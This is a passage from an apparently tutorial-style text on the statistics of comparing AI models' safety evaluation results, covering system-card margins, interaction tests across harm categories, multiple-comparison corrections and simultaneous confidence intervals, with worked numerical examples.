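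Opus 5's margin is slightly wider for suicide and self-harm (±0.20 points) than for the pooled rate, and much wider for disordered eating. On disordered eating, Opus 5 scored 96.89% (±0.56) and the earlier Opus 4.8 scored 97.70% (±0.47). If these are 95% margins and the errors are independent, Opus 5's rate is lower by 0.1 to 1.5 points, which supports Anthropic's statement that this area contributed to the model's lower overall score. Anthropic also names illegal substances as a cause, but its single-request tables have no row for them. Dividing results by model setting also widens the margins. For Claude Opus 4.1, in 2025, Anthropic reported a margin of ±0.29 points overall, ±0.46 for standard thinking and ±0.36 for extended thinking.

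In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 scored highest at 69% (±9 points) and Mythos 5 scored lowest at 54% (±14), although Mythos 5 scored highest on single requests in the same area. On the same assumptions, the interval for the 15-point gap just includes zero, so this reversal could be due to chance. Anthropic warns against comparing scores from longer conversations across risk areas, because each area has its own grading rubric.

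OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a more detailed breakdown but less information about uncertainty. Its main safety table scores seven models in eight harm categories to three decimal places, without intervals or prompt counts. The extremism category may have had 53 prompts, since its scores below 1.000 are 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981, which match 49, 51 and 52 safe responses out of 53. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol gave two more safe responses than GPT-5.5 in that category. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI gives a newer version of Sol a score of 0.906, which would be 48 out of 53.

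OpenAI singles out gore as the one category in which the GPT-5.6 models do not perform similarly to earlier ones. The gore scores are consistent with a set of 65 prompts, and on that assumption the unsafe share was 20% for GPT-5.5, 29% for Sol, 40% for Terra and 42% for Luna. The formula for independent samples gives an interval of about −5 to 24 percentage points for Sol's increase over GPT-5.5 and about 5 to 35 for Terra's. The evidence of a decline in safety is therefore much stronger for Terra and Luna than for Sol. A paired calculation might settle the question for Sol, but it requires the results for individual prompts.

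Another row is hard to interpret because its category changed. OpenAI merged its former harassment category into hate, but the merged row's scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (0.808, 0.927 and 0.943) are the same as their scores for hate alone in OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5. In that card, the same models scored between 0.706 and 0.810 on harassment, so their scores in the merged row appear to predate the merger. If so, the perfect scores of GPT-5.5, Terra and Luna in that row come from a different mix of prompts and do not show an improvement over GPT-5.4.

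OpenAI also compared Sol with GPT-5.5 on a sample of real ChatGPT conversations by having Sol write a new final reply to each. This sample weights each kind of request by how often it occurs. For sexual content, the estimated rate of violations rose from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, whereas Sol had scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the hard prompts (0.948 against 0.944). Both results can be correct because they apply to different mixes of requests. OpenAI counts the rise as statistically significant at the 10% level, without correcting for the number of categories it tested.

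The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has separate tables for users under 18, tasks in which the model takes actions, and prompts with images. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for each model's refusal rate on the fixed list of jailbreaks, which covers biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. A reader who uses these to calculate an interval for the difference between two models has to treat the models' results as independent.

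## Testing whether a difference varies between subgroups

An analyst who runs McNemar's exact test separately on each harm category finds a significant difference between models A and B only in cybercrime, where the p-value is 0.04. For fraud it is 0.15. These p-values do not justify reporting that A is less safe than B on cybercrime but not on fraud. A alone failed on 10 cybercrime prompts and B alone on 2, while the counts for fraud are 9 and 3. If B alone, rather than A alone, had failed on one of those 10 cybercrime prompts, the two categories would have had identical counts.

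### Why two p-values cannot show that subgroups differ

A's attack success rate (ASR) is 16 points higher than B's for cybercrime and 12 points higher for fraud. These two differences are 4 points apart (standard error 9.4, p = 0.67). So the data give no reason to think that the difference between A and B varies between the categories, even though it is significant in only one of them.

Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, illustrated the error with two invented experiments. One estimates an effect of 25 and the other an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. Only the estimate of 25 is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, which chance could easily produce. Gelman and Stern (2006) made the same point in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. The problem also arises when the p-values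 are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (Gelman, 2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would read as no evidence and very strong evidence. If the experiments are equally precise, the two estimates differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of their difference.

Separate significance tests often give different results even when the effect is the same size in every subgroup. If each of two tests has a 50% chance of detecting the effect, exactly one will be significant half the time. One of the eight categories reached significance, which is roughly what we would expect with 50 prompts per category and a true gap of 6 points in every category.

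The error is common in published research. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex. Only 48 supported the claim with a valid comparison. In 111, the researchers had tested males and females separately and treated a significant result in only one sex as a sex difference. In another 18, the researchers compared the sexes and found no significant difference, but made the claim anyway. An earlier survey, *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, found the right test in only 29% of the analyses that needed it.

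Separate tests can also miss a real difference between subgroups when the effects run in opposite directions, as Olivier and colleagues point out. In the running example, A alone failed on 7 harassment prompts and B alone on 2, while for medical misinformation the counts are reversed. Both categories have an exact p-value of 0.18, so neither result is significant when tested separately. But the differences in ASR are 10 and −10 points, and the 20-point gap between them has a standard error of 8.2 and a p-value of 0.015.

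### The difference of differences

The quantity to test is the interaction, which is the difference between subgroups in the size of an effect. For two models and two subgroups, it is a difference of differences:

interaction = (A's ASR − B's ASR in one subgroup) − (A's ASR − B's ASR in the other)

If the subgroups contain separate prompts, its standard error is

standard error = √( (standard error in one subgroup)² + (standard error in the other)² )

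One test compares medical misinformation with the other seven categories combined. On the 50 medical prompts, the difference is −10.0 points, with a standard error of 5.8. On the other 350 prompts, A alone failed on 46 and B alone on 17, so the difference is 8.3 points, with a standard error of 2.2.

interaction = −10.0 − 8.3 = −18.3 points

standard error = √(5.83² + 2.22²) = 6.2 points

The estimate is 2.9 standard errors from zero, so the p-value is about 0.003, and the 95% interval runs from −30.5 to −6.1 points. Medical misinformation differs significantly from the other categories, even though its own result was not significant.

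This p-value is evidence that the gap between A and B on medical prompts differs from the gap on other prompts. It does not establish that B is less safe than A on medical prompts, because that depends only on the gap on those prompts.

The bootstrap version resamples the 50 medical prompts and the other 350 separately and computes the interaction each time. The percentile interval is close to the formula's. A permutation test instead shuffles the category labels among the 400 prompts, which simulates the case where category is unrelated to the gap between the models.

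Some subgroups share source material, for example when testers translate the same requests into two languages. The differences in the two languages then tend to rise and fall together, so the formula for separate prompts no longer applies. The bootstrap should redraw whole requests, keeping both translations of each request together. Alternatively, the analyst can subtract one language's paired score from the other's for each request and use the standard error of the mean of the results.

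### One test for all eight categories

Comparing medical misinformation with everything else is one of many comparisons that the analyst could have made. Cochran's Q, a standard test for variation across subgroups, covers all of them at once. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial-Level Subgroup Analysis*, explain its use in medical trials. For the harm categories it is

Q = sum over categories of [ (difference in the category − weighted average)² / (standard error in the category)² ]

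The weighted average weights each category by 1 divided by its squared standard error, so categories with more precise estimates count more. If the true difference were the same in every category, Q would average 7, one less than the number of categories, and would exceed 14.1 in 5% of repetitions. In the running example, Q is 11.6, which gives a p-value of 0.11.

Q gives 41% of its weight to the weapons category, whose standard error is small but untrustworthy because the category has only two discordant pairs. Another version of the test avoids this problem by using only how the discordant pairs split. Of the 72 discordant pairs, 48 (two thirds) go against A. If that share were the same in every category, about six of the nine medical pairs would go against A, but only two do. Summing the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by its expected variance, gives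 11.5 and a p-value of 0.12. Both p-values are approximate because the counts are small.

The overall test finds no significant variation, while the test of medical misinformation against the rest gives a p-value of 0.003. The two disagree partly because the overall test also looks for variation among the other seven categories, where there is almost none. Those seven have a Q of 4.4, below the 6 that chance alone would produce on average. Including them raises the threshold for significance from 3.8, for a single comparison, to 14.1, while adding little to the statistic. *Statistical paradoxes and omnibus tests* concludes that disagreements of this kind are reasonable and not a paradox.

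It also matters whether the analyst chose the comparison before or after seeing the results. The square root of Q, here 3.4, is the largest number of standard errors from zero that any comparison among the categories could reach, whatever the weights. The p-value of 0.11 means that if all eight categories were equally affected, an analyst who searched every weighting would find a comparison at least 3.4 standard errors from zero about one time in nine. The medical comparison is 2.9 standard errors from zero, and such a search would find one at least that large more often than that.

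The right p-value depends on what else the analyst would have reported. If the company with the health app had named medical misinformation before the test, the p-value of 0.003 would be correct. If the analyst looked through all eight categories and picked the one that differed most from the rest, the chance of finding at least one p-value that low is up to eight times higher, or about 0.03. If the analyst would also have reported pairs of categories or any other interesting grouping, the overall test is more appropriate. Olivier and colleagues recommend treating an interaction nobody predicted as exploratory, even when it is significant. Medical misinformation is therefore a good candidate for retesting on new prompts, because the hypothesis would then come before the data.

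When several models take the same test, Mandujano Reyes recommends running an overall significance test first, then individual comparisons corrected for multiple testing. In a simulation with four equally good models and 400 questions, uncorrected comparisons of every pair gave at least one false positive 19% of the time, against 5% for a single overall test. The same order suits subgroups, unless the testers specified one comparison in advance. Because interaction tests are unlikely to detect real interactions, some analysts use a 10% significance level for them. Godolphin and colleagues accept this if the analysts agree on it beforehand.

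### How many prompts an interaction needs

With 18% of prompts discordant, as in the running example, testers need about 390 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two models. To have the same chance of detecting that the difference between the models is 6 points larger in one subgroup than in another, they need about four times as many prompts in total, or roughly 1,560.

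Suppose half of the prompts are plain requests and half are disguised. Each half has half the data, so the standard error of its difference is √2 times that of the overall difference. The interaction is one half's difference minus the other's, and the subtraction multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the overall difference, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times the data.

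Interactions are also often smaller than the overall effect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), Gelman assumes that a typical interaction is half as large, which requires another fourfold increase. Gelman's follow-up (2023) shows how much the answer depends on that assumption. His patterns translate into the following requirements when the overall difference between two models is 6 points:

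| Difference in one half (points) | Difference in the other half (points) | Interaction (points) | Prompts needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 390 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 1,560 |
| 4.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 6,240 |

A test with an 80% chance of detecting the overall difference has only a 10% chance of detecting a 3-point interaction. The estimates that do reach significance are on average more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can pass the threshold.

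Researchers often follow up an effect found in one subgroup by adding a second subgroup of the same size, in which they expect the effect to vanish. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculates that if the original study had 80% power, the enlarged study has only 51% power to detect the interaction. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of vanishing, the enlarged study needs four times as many people in each group as the original. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise bases its recommendations on whether the second subgroup reverses the effect, removes it or only weakens it.

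With the 400 prompts in the running example, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 18 points between one category and the other seven, or about 24 points between two single categories. The medical interaction was detectable only because it is three times the overall difference. Smaller variation between categories could well exist, and this test would probably miss it.

### A cautionary prompt for four clinical models

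Afrasyab (2026) tested all of this on real data in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, a single-author company preprint from July 2026. Koyar Afrasyab is a physician who founded Kinvectum AB, the healthcare consultancy that funded the work.

The comparison is between two prompts instead of two models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each answered 300 medical questions twice, once with each prompt, giving 1,200 pairs of answers. With the standard prompt, the model was asked to give an accurate and safe answer. With the cautionary prompt, it also had to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it was not. A judge model, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled an answer unsafe if it was definite despite insufficient or contradictory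 information and did not properly acknowledge the uncertainty or ask for the missing information.

The unsafe share fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, a reduction of 24.7 points (95% interval 21.8 to 27.7). In 348 pairs only the answer to the standard prompt was unsafe, and in 52 only the answer to the cautionary prompt was unsafe. The formula for 1,200 independent pairs gives almost exactly the same interval, but these pairs come from 300 questions that all four models answered. If the models tend to respond to the prompt in the same way on the same question, the interval is too narrow.

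The reductions differ widely between models. The last column shows the change in correct diagnoses on a separate set of 330 pairs in which the case contained all the necessary information.

| Model | Unsafe, standard prompt | Unsafe, cautionary prompt | Reduction in points (95% interval) | Change in correct diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 (37.0 to 49.0) | −7 |
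| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 (24.0 to 36.3) | −58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 (13.3 to 25.3) | −2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 (2.0 to 10.7) | −10 |

Afrasyab ran 13 significance tests: one overall, four by model, three by source of questions and five by type of question. Twelve remained significant after he applied the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, which make the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests. But each one tests only whether the prompt had an effect within a group, so the results cannot show whether the effect varies between groups.

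A joint interaction test, based on a logistic regression that allows for repeated questions, tests the null hypothesis that the prompt changes the odds of an unsafe answer by the same factor in all four models. The statistic is 52.2, far above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level, so Afrasyab rightly concludes that the effect should be reported for each model separately. The diagnoses also support separate reporting. Gemini became safer by this measure but largely stopped being useful, as its correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%.

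The preprint contains no such test for the types of question:

| Type of question | Pairs | Unsafe, standard prompt | Unsafe, cautionary prompt | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical details removed | 572 | 46.5% | 14.9% | 31.6 (27.4 to 35.7) |
| Test results removed | 176 | 54.5% | 26.7% | 27.8 (19.9 to 36.4) |
| Context uncertain | 204 | 34.3% | 15.2% | 19.1 (13.2 to 25.5) |
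| Reworded only | 84 | 65.5% | 46.4% | 19.0 (6.0 to 32.1) |
| Full information | 164 | 64.0% | 57.3% | 6.7 (−1.8 to 15.2) |

Full-information cases are the only group without a significant reduction (corrected p = 0.16), and Afrasyab takes this as a sign that the prompt works mainly when information is missing. The significance labels alone do not support that reading. By the same reasoning, the prompt would work on reworded questions but not on full-information cases, yet the difference between those two reductions is not significant (12.3 points, standard error about 7.9, p = 0.12).

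The published intervals do support a difference in reductions between question types, though. If the five reductions are treated as independent, Q is about 32, and a value above 9.5 would be significant. The most useful comparison is between full-information cases and those with test results removed, because both come from the same collection of diagnostic cases. Their reductions differ by 21 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 33. The other types come partly or wholly from other collections, so differences involving them could be due to the source as well as the type of question.

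A further experiment on a smaller set of questions helps explain the overall effect. A prompt with the same section headings but no instruction to hold back reduced the share of unsafe answers by 9.0 points, and adding the instruction reduced it by another 14.8 points. When the prompt combined the headings with an instruction to commit to an answer, the unsafe share rose to 79.8%, so the judge was not simply rating answers as safe because of their format.

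The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, relabelled the same 1,200 pairs, the reduction fell by nearly half, to 13.1 points. Of the 3,534 answers that both judges labelled, GPT-5.4-nano alone called 1,147 unsafe and Sonnet alone called 15 unsafe. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the disputed answers and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 they could judge. GPT-5.4-nano also labelled most full-information answers unsafe under the standard prompt, even though the definition requires that information be insufficient or contradictory.

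The choice of judge can affect the interaction as well as the overall effect. The judges' unsafe rates differed by 54 points for Gemini and by 5 for Grok, so some of the variation between models may come from the judge.

### Points, ratios and odds

Whether an effect varies between subgroups also depends on the scale. The order of Gemini and Grok changes with the scale in the table below, which expresses the same reductions in three ways.

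| Model | Reduction in points | Share of unsafe answers removed | Odds of an unsafe answer divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 | 74% | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 | 37% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 42% | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 | 53% | 2.3 |

Gemini gained nearly five times as many percentage points as Grok, and its odds ratio was also larger. But the prompt removed over half of Grok's unsafe answers and only slightly more than a third of Gemini's. Grok could not have gained 30 points, because only 12% of its answers were unsafe to begin with.

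The choice of scale also changes the significance of the interaction. The difference between Gemini and Grok is about six standard errors from zero in points but about one as a ratio, because Grok's 53% reduction comes from a fall from 36 unsafe answers to 17. Claude Opus 4.8 gains most on every scale, so the conclusion that the four models differ doesn't depend on which scale is used.

White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, found the same pattern in a trial of ultrasound for infants with suspected hip problems. Ultrasound lowered the share of infants who received treatment from 97% to 68% when doctors' suspicion was strong, and from 32% to 28% when it was moderate. The risk ratios did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.14), but the risk differences and odds ratios did (p < 0.001). The results differ because each test has a different null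 hypothesis. In the moderate-suspicion group, treatment would have fallen from 32% to 23% if the risk ratio had matched the strong-suspicion group's, and to 4% if the risk difference had matched.

An analyst who tries every scale can therefore often choose whether to find an interaction. White and Elbourne recommend choosing in advance the scale on which the effect is most likely to be constant. That would be the risk ratio for a safety measure that blocks the same share of harmful responses on every topic. An operator who wants to know where the measure prevents the most harmful responses still needs the result in percentage points.

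Changing the scale can usually remove an interaction when the effect differs between subgroups only in size, but not when it reverses direction. A has the higher ASR in seven categories and B has the higher ASR in medical misinformation, whether they are compared by difference, ratio or odds ratio. If that reversal is real, no single number can describe how A and B compare, but the evidence for it is only nine discordant pairs.

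## Many comparisons and the largest difference found

Suppose that two models are equally safe in all eight harm categories, and an analyst tests each category at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. At the 10% level, which OpenAI used for its estimates from real ChatGPT conversations, the chance would be 57%.

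Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate, and they call the set of tests it covers a family of comparisons. McNemar's exact test keeps the rate somewhat lower because it is conservative when there are few discordant pairs. In the running example, with 2 to 12 discordant pairs per category, the rate is about 19%. So even if models A and B were equally safe in every category, about one evaluation in five would show at least one "significant" category, as this one does with cybercrime.

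### How fast the comparisons multiply

Comparing two models across eight categories is a small test. Five models make ten pairs, and each further division of the data multiplies the number of comparisons. The last column of the table gives the average number of false positives at the 5% level if the models don't differ.

| Test | Comparisons | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 models, 8 categories | 8 | 0.4 |
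| 5 models, 8 categories | 80 | 4 |
| 5 models, 8 categories, 7 languages | 560 | 28 |
| The same, with 2 judges | 1,120 | 56 |

Two judges label the same responses, so their false positives tend to coincide. This makes the number of false positives less predictable but does not lower the average.

Developers also compare versions of their instructions to a model. In Arawjo's example, eight models and five prompt designs make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. The number of subgroups of people grows even faster. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that n yes-or-no attributes divide a population into 2ⁿ groups. Their European example has three such attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, for a total of 2,592 groups. Testing for abuse aimed at each group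 would take 129,600 prompts at 50 per group.

The number of comparisons must include those the analyst looked at but did not report. An analyst who scans 56 combinations of category and language and writes up the three most striking ones has made 56 comparisons. A reader who sees only three p-values cannot know the total, so the report has to state it.

### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

The best-known warning about searching through subgroups comes from a trial of heart-attack treatments. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) randomly assigned 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals to streptokinase (a clot-dissolving drug), aspirin, both or neither. Aspirin produced a highly significant reduction in vascular deaths over five weeks.

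The paper also divides the patients by astrological sign. Aspirin appeared to increase mortality by 9% (standard error 13) among patients born under Gemini or Libra, and reduced it by 28% (standard error 5) among those born under the other ten signs. According to SHEU's *Astrology aspirin and your heart*, the researchers had agreed to a request for a subgroup analysis, but published the one by star sign first. Wiki Journal Club's *ISIS-2* notes that they put it at the top of their subgroup figure.

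An interaction test would not have shown that the result was noise. The two effects differ by 37 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, which gives a p-value of about 0.008. But twelve signs form 66 pairs. If aspirin works equally well under every sign, testing all 66 pairs will find, on average, about one difference this extreme in every two trials.

The zodiac result resembles the medical misinformation result in the running example, where one subgroup also goes against the overall result and the uncorrected interaction test gives a p-value of 0.003. However, eight categories give fewer chances for a false positive than 66 pairs of signs. A model could also plausibly be worse at medical questions than at others, whereas nobody has a reason to expect aspirin not to work for Libras. The medical result is therefore more credible, though its p-value alone would not make it much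 more credible than the zodiac result.

### Three corrections

Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With eight tests, a p-value must be at most 0.05/8 = 0.00625 to count as significant. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the eight separate chances, which is 5%, so the correction works whether or not the tests are independent. An analyst can also multiply each p-value by eight and compare the result with 0.05. For cybercrime, the adjusted p-value is 0.31.

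Holm's correction, from 1979, is less strict but gives the same protection:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/7, the one after that with 0.05/6, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails. That one and all larger ones are not significant.

Holm's correction can shrink the divisor after each significant result because that result is either a real difference or a false positive that the earlier threshold already allowed for, so only the remaining tests need protection against false positives. Every result that is significant under Bonferroni's correction is also significant under Holm's, and sometimes others are too, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's for p-values.

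The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a threshold of 0.05 × rank / 8.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than its threshold.
4. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant, even if some of them exceed their own thresholds.

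The table applies the three corrections to the exact p-values of the running example.

| Rank | Category | Exact p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybercrime | 0.039 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | Fraud | 0.146 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | Harassment | 0.180 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | Medical misinformation | 0.180 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
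| 5 | Privacy | 0.388 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | Weapons | 0.500 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | Self-harm | 0.727 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | Hate speech | 0.727 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

No category is significant after any of the corrections. Holm's procedure stops at its first test, cybercrime, and no p-value is below its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold. Three categories had too few discordant pairs to pass Bonferroni's threshold, however those pairs split. Weapons has two, so its smallest possible p-value is 0.5. Self-harm and hate speech have eight each, and even a split of 8 to 0 would give a p-value of 0.0078, which is still above the threshold.

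The corrections differ when there is more to find. Suppose that the testers had used 200 prompts per category and every count had been four times as large:

| Category | Discordant pairs | Exact p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 40 v 8 | below 0.0001 | yes | yes | yes |
| Fraud | 36 v 12 | 0.0007 | yes | yes | yes |
| Harassment | 28 v 8 | 0.0012 | yes | yes | yes |
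| Medical misinformation | 8 v 28 | 0.0012 | yes | yes | yes |
| Weapons | 8 v 0 | 0.0078 | no | yes | yes |
| Privacy | 32 v 16 | 0.029 | no | no | yes |
| Self-harm | 20 v 12 | 0.215 | no | no | no |
| Hate speech | 20 v 12 | 0.215 | no | no | no |

Holm's correction adds weapons to the significant categories, because its p-value is the fifth smallest and only has to fall below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Benjamini-Hochberg also adds privacy, but its guarantee is weaker. If no category truly differs, any significant result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some differences are real, the procedure allows a few false results among many true ones.

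### No significant category, yet a significant difference

With the actual 50 prompts per category, the overall comparison of A and B has a p-value of about 0.005, but no single category shows a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. These results are consistent because the overall test uses all 72 discordant pairs, while no category has more than 12.

Suppose that A's attack success rate (ASR) is 6 points higher in every category. The standard error within a category is about 6 points, so each true difference is only about one standard error from zero. A test at the Bonferroni threshold would detect the difference in a given category about 4% of the time, and all eight tests would miss it about 70% of the time. We should therefore expect no significant categories even when a moderate difference is spread across the whole list. It would be a mistake to conclude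 from the corrected table that A and B do not differ in any category, because a non-significant result does not show equality.

A correction can also change which differences are significant in a very large test. *evalci* applies Holm's correction to nine models' published accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and the formula for separate samples gives each an uncorrected p-value between 0.01 and 0.03.

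The correction covers all 36 pairs, although the paper highlights only eight. Under Holm's procedure, this choice made no difference to the three gaps. The other 33 pairs passed easily, so the procedure divided the significance threshold by three when it reached these gaps, as it would have in a family of eight. Bonferroni's correction would have divided the threshold by 36 or by 8, depending on how many pairs it covered.

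Analysts who correct permutation tests for many comparisons need more shuffles, or a formula for the p-value, because the number of shuffles limits how small a p-value the test can produce. In the example, the significant gaps between neighbours all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 0.0001. This suggests that the test used about 10,000 shuffles, which would make 0.0001 the smallest p-value it could produce. With the 1,120 comparisons in the first table, the smallest possible Bonferroni-adjusted p-value would then be about 0.11, so no difference would be significant, however large.

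### What belongs in one family

A family of tests should include every comparison that could have produced the claim. If the claim is that A and B differ in at least one harm category, the family is the eight category tests. Whether A and B differ overall is a separate question, and the analyst would have tested this and reported the result regardless of the category results.

Whether the overall difference is significant can depend on which tests are corrected together. If the overall test is included with the other eight in a family of nine, Bonferroni's correction raises its exact p-value from 0.0063 to 0.057, which is no longer significant at 5%. The less conservative mid-p value rises from 0.0046 to 0.041 and remains significant. An analyst can avoid this problem by fixing the order of the tests in advance. The analyst first tests the overall difference at 5%, then tests the categories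 with Holm's correction only if the overall difference is significant. The chance of any false positive in the whole sequence is still at most 5%.

Declaring the family of comparisons in advance prevents analysts from changing it to fit the results. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested how the design of software tools affects the AI agents that use them. Wang named seven main comparisons beforehand, each pooled over three models, and all seven met their criteria after correction. Results for individual models were supplementary, so they did not enlarge the family.

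A claim that requires every test to pass needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose an operator will replace A with B only if B is no worse than A, within a margin, in all eight categories. B must then pass eight non-inferiority tests. If B is worse by more than the margin in one category, the operator wrongly accepts the claim only if that category's test gives a false positive, which has at most a 5% chance. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a similar rule for fairness audits as the "pessimist's model", which presumes that a system is unfair until the data show otherwise for every group. Their "optimist's model" presumes fairness until some group's results contradict it, so each additional group adds a chance of a false alarm and a correction is necessary.

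### Should exploratory results be corrected?

Many researchers object to correcting for multiple comparisons when they present results only as leads for further study. The fraud prompts provide the same evidence whether or not the analyst also looked at privacy. Yet after correction, two laboratories with identical fraud data could reach different verdicts because one tested more categories.

Corrections also make real differences harder to detect. If A's ASR on cybercrime were truly 16 points higher than B's, a test with 50 prompts would detect the difference about 69% of the time without a correction and 39% of the time with the Bonferroni correction. In safety work, missing a weakness can be worse than a false alarm, because further testing can correct a false alarm.

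Searching through the categories changes which results readers see, even though it leaves the fraud data alone. An analyst who reports the most striking of eight categories would have reported a different one if chance had made it more striking. Labelling the result exploratory helps only if people treat it that way, and they can easily drop the label when they quote a sentence such as "A is much weaker on cybercrime". Analysts can reasonably leave exploratory results uncorrected if they list every comparison, state that none is confirmed, and base no decision on the results before a retest.

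The right error control depends on how much harm an error could do. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish between certifying that a model performs adequately for certain groups and flagging groups for which it performs badly. A false certificate could leave people exposed to harm, so they control the family-wise error rate when certifying. They consider a false flag less serious and control only the false discovery rate when flagging. In red-teaming, a false discovery rate of 10% is acceptable for a list of categories that need more testing, but a public list of categories in which a model is safe should not contain even one mistake.

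### Intervals need correction too

Replacing p-values with confidence intervals does not remove the problem. If each of eight independent intervals has a 95% chance of containing its true value, the chance that all eight do is only 66%. Choosing the most striking interval to report makes that interval less reliable. If the eight true differences are equal, the interval around the highest observed difference contains the true value only about 82% of the time, and when it misses, it is almost always too high.

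Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them contain their true values in 95% of repetitions. They therefore remain valid whichever category an analyst picks out afterwards. The bootstrap can find the necessary width from the largest deviation in each redraw:

1. Redraw 50 prompts with replacement from each category, keeping both models' labels with each prompt.
2. In each category, subtract the observed difference between A and B from the redrawn one, and divide the result by the category's standard error.
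3. Ignore the signs, and record the largest of the eight results.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the multiplier.
6. Extend each category's interval by the multiplier times its standard error on both sides.

Step 2 puts the categories on a common scale so that a category with a large standard error does not determine the multiplier for all of them. The multiplier is chosen so that, in 95% of redraws, every category is within that many standard errors of its observed value.

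With eight independent categories and normally distributed errors, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.73, the value used in the table. The bootstrap gives a slightly larger multiplier for the running example because the counts are small whole numbers and their errors are only approximately normal.

| Category | Difference, A − B (points) | Separate 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
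|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 16 | 3 to 29 | −2 to 34 |
| Fraud | 12 | −1 to 25 | −6 to 30 |
| Harassment | 10 | −1 to 21 | −6 to 26 |
| Privacy | 8 | −5 to 21 | −11 to 27 |
| Self-harm | 4 | −7 to 15 | −11 to 19 |
| Hate speech | 4 | −7 to 15 | −11 to 19 |
| Weapons | 4 | −1 to 9 | −4 to 12 |
| Medical misinformation | −10 | −21 to 1 | −26 to 6 |

The interval for cybercrime now includes zero, in agreement with the corrected p-values. The wider intervals still rule out a difference as large as 40 points in any category, but in most categories they include differences large enough to matter.

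This bootstrap is unreliable with small samples. About 13% of redraws contain neither of the two discordant weapons prompts, and versions that recompute the standard error in every redraw get zero in those cases. Arawjo tested a bootstrap of the largest deviation in simulated comparisons of 3 to 20 models. With 15 yes-or-no items, all of its nominal 95% intervals contained their true values in only 78% of repetitions. This coverage rose to 93% with 50 items and 95% with 100.

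For fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction, which reverses the calculation that gave 34%. For all eight intervals to contain their true values 95% of the time, each must do so with probability 0.95^(1/8), or 99.36%, which again gives a multiplier of 2.73. The correction averaged at least 95% coverage at every sample size for each type of score when paired with an interval formula suited to small samples. The table's multiplier of 2.73 is therefore sound, but a small-sample formula would be safer than the ordinary standard errors, especially for weapons.

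### When comparisons share data

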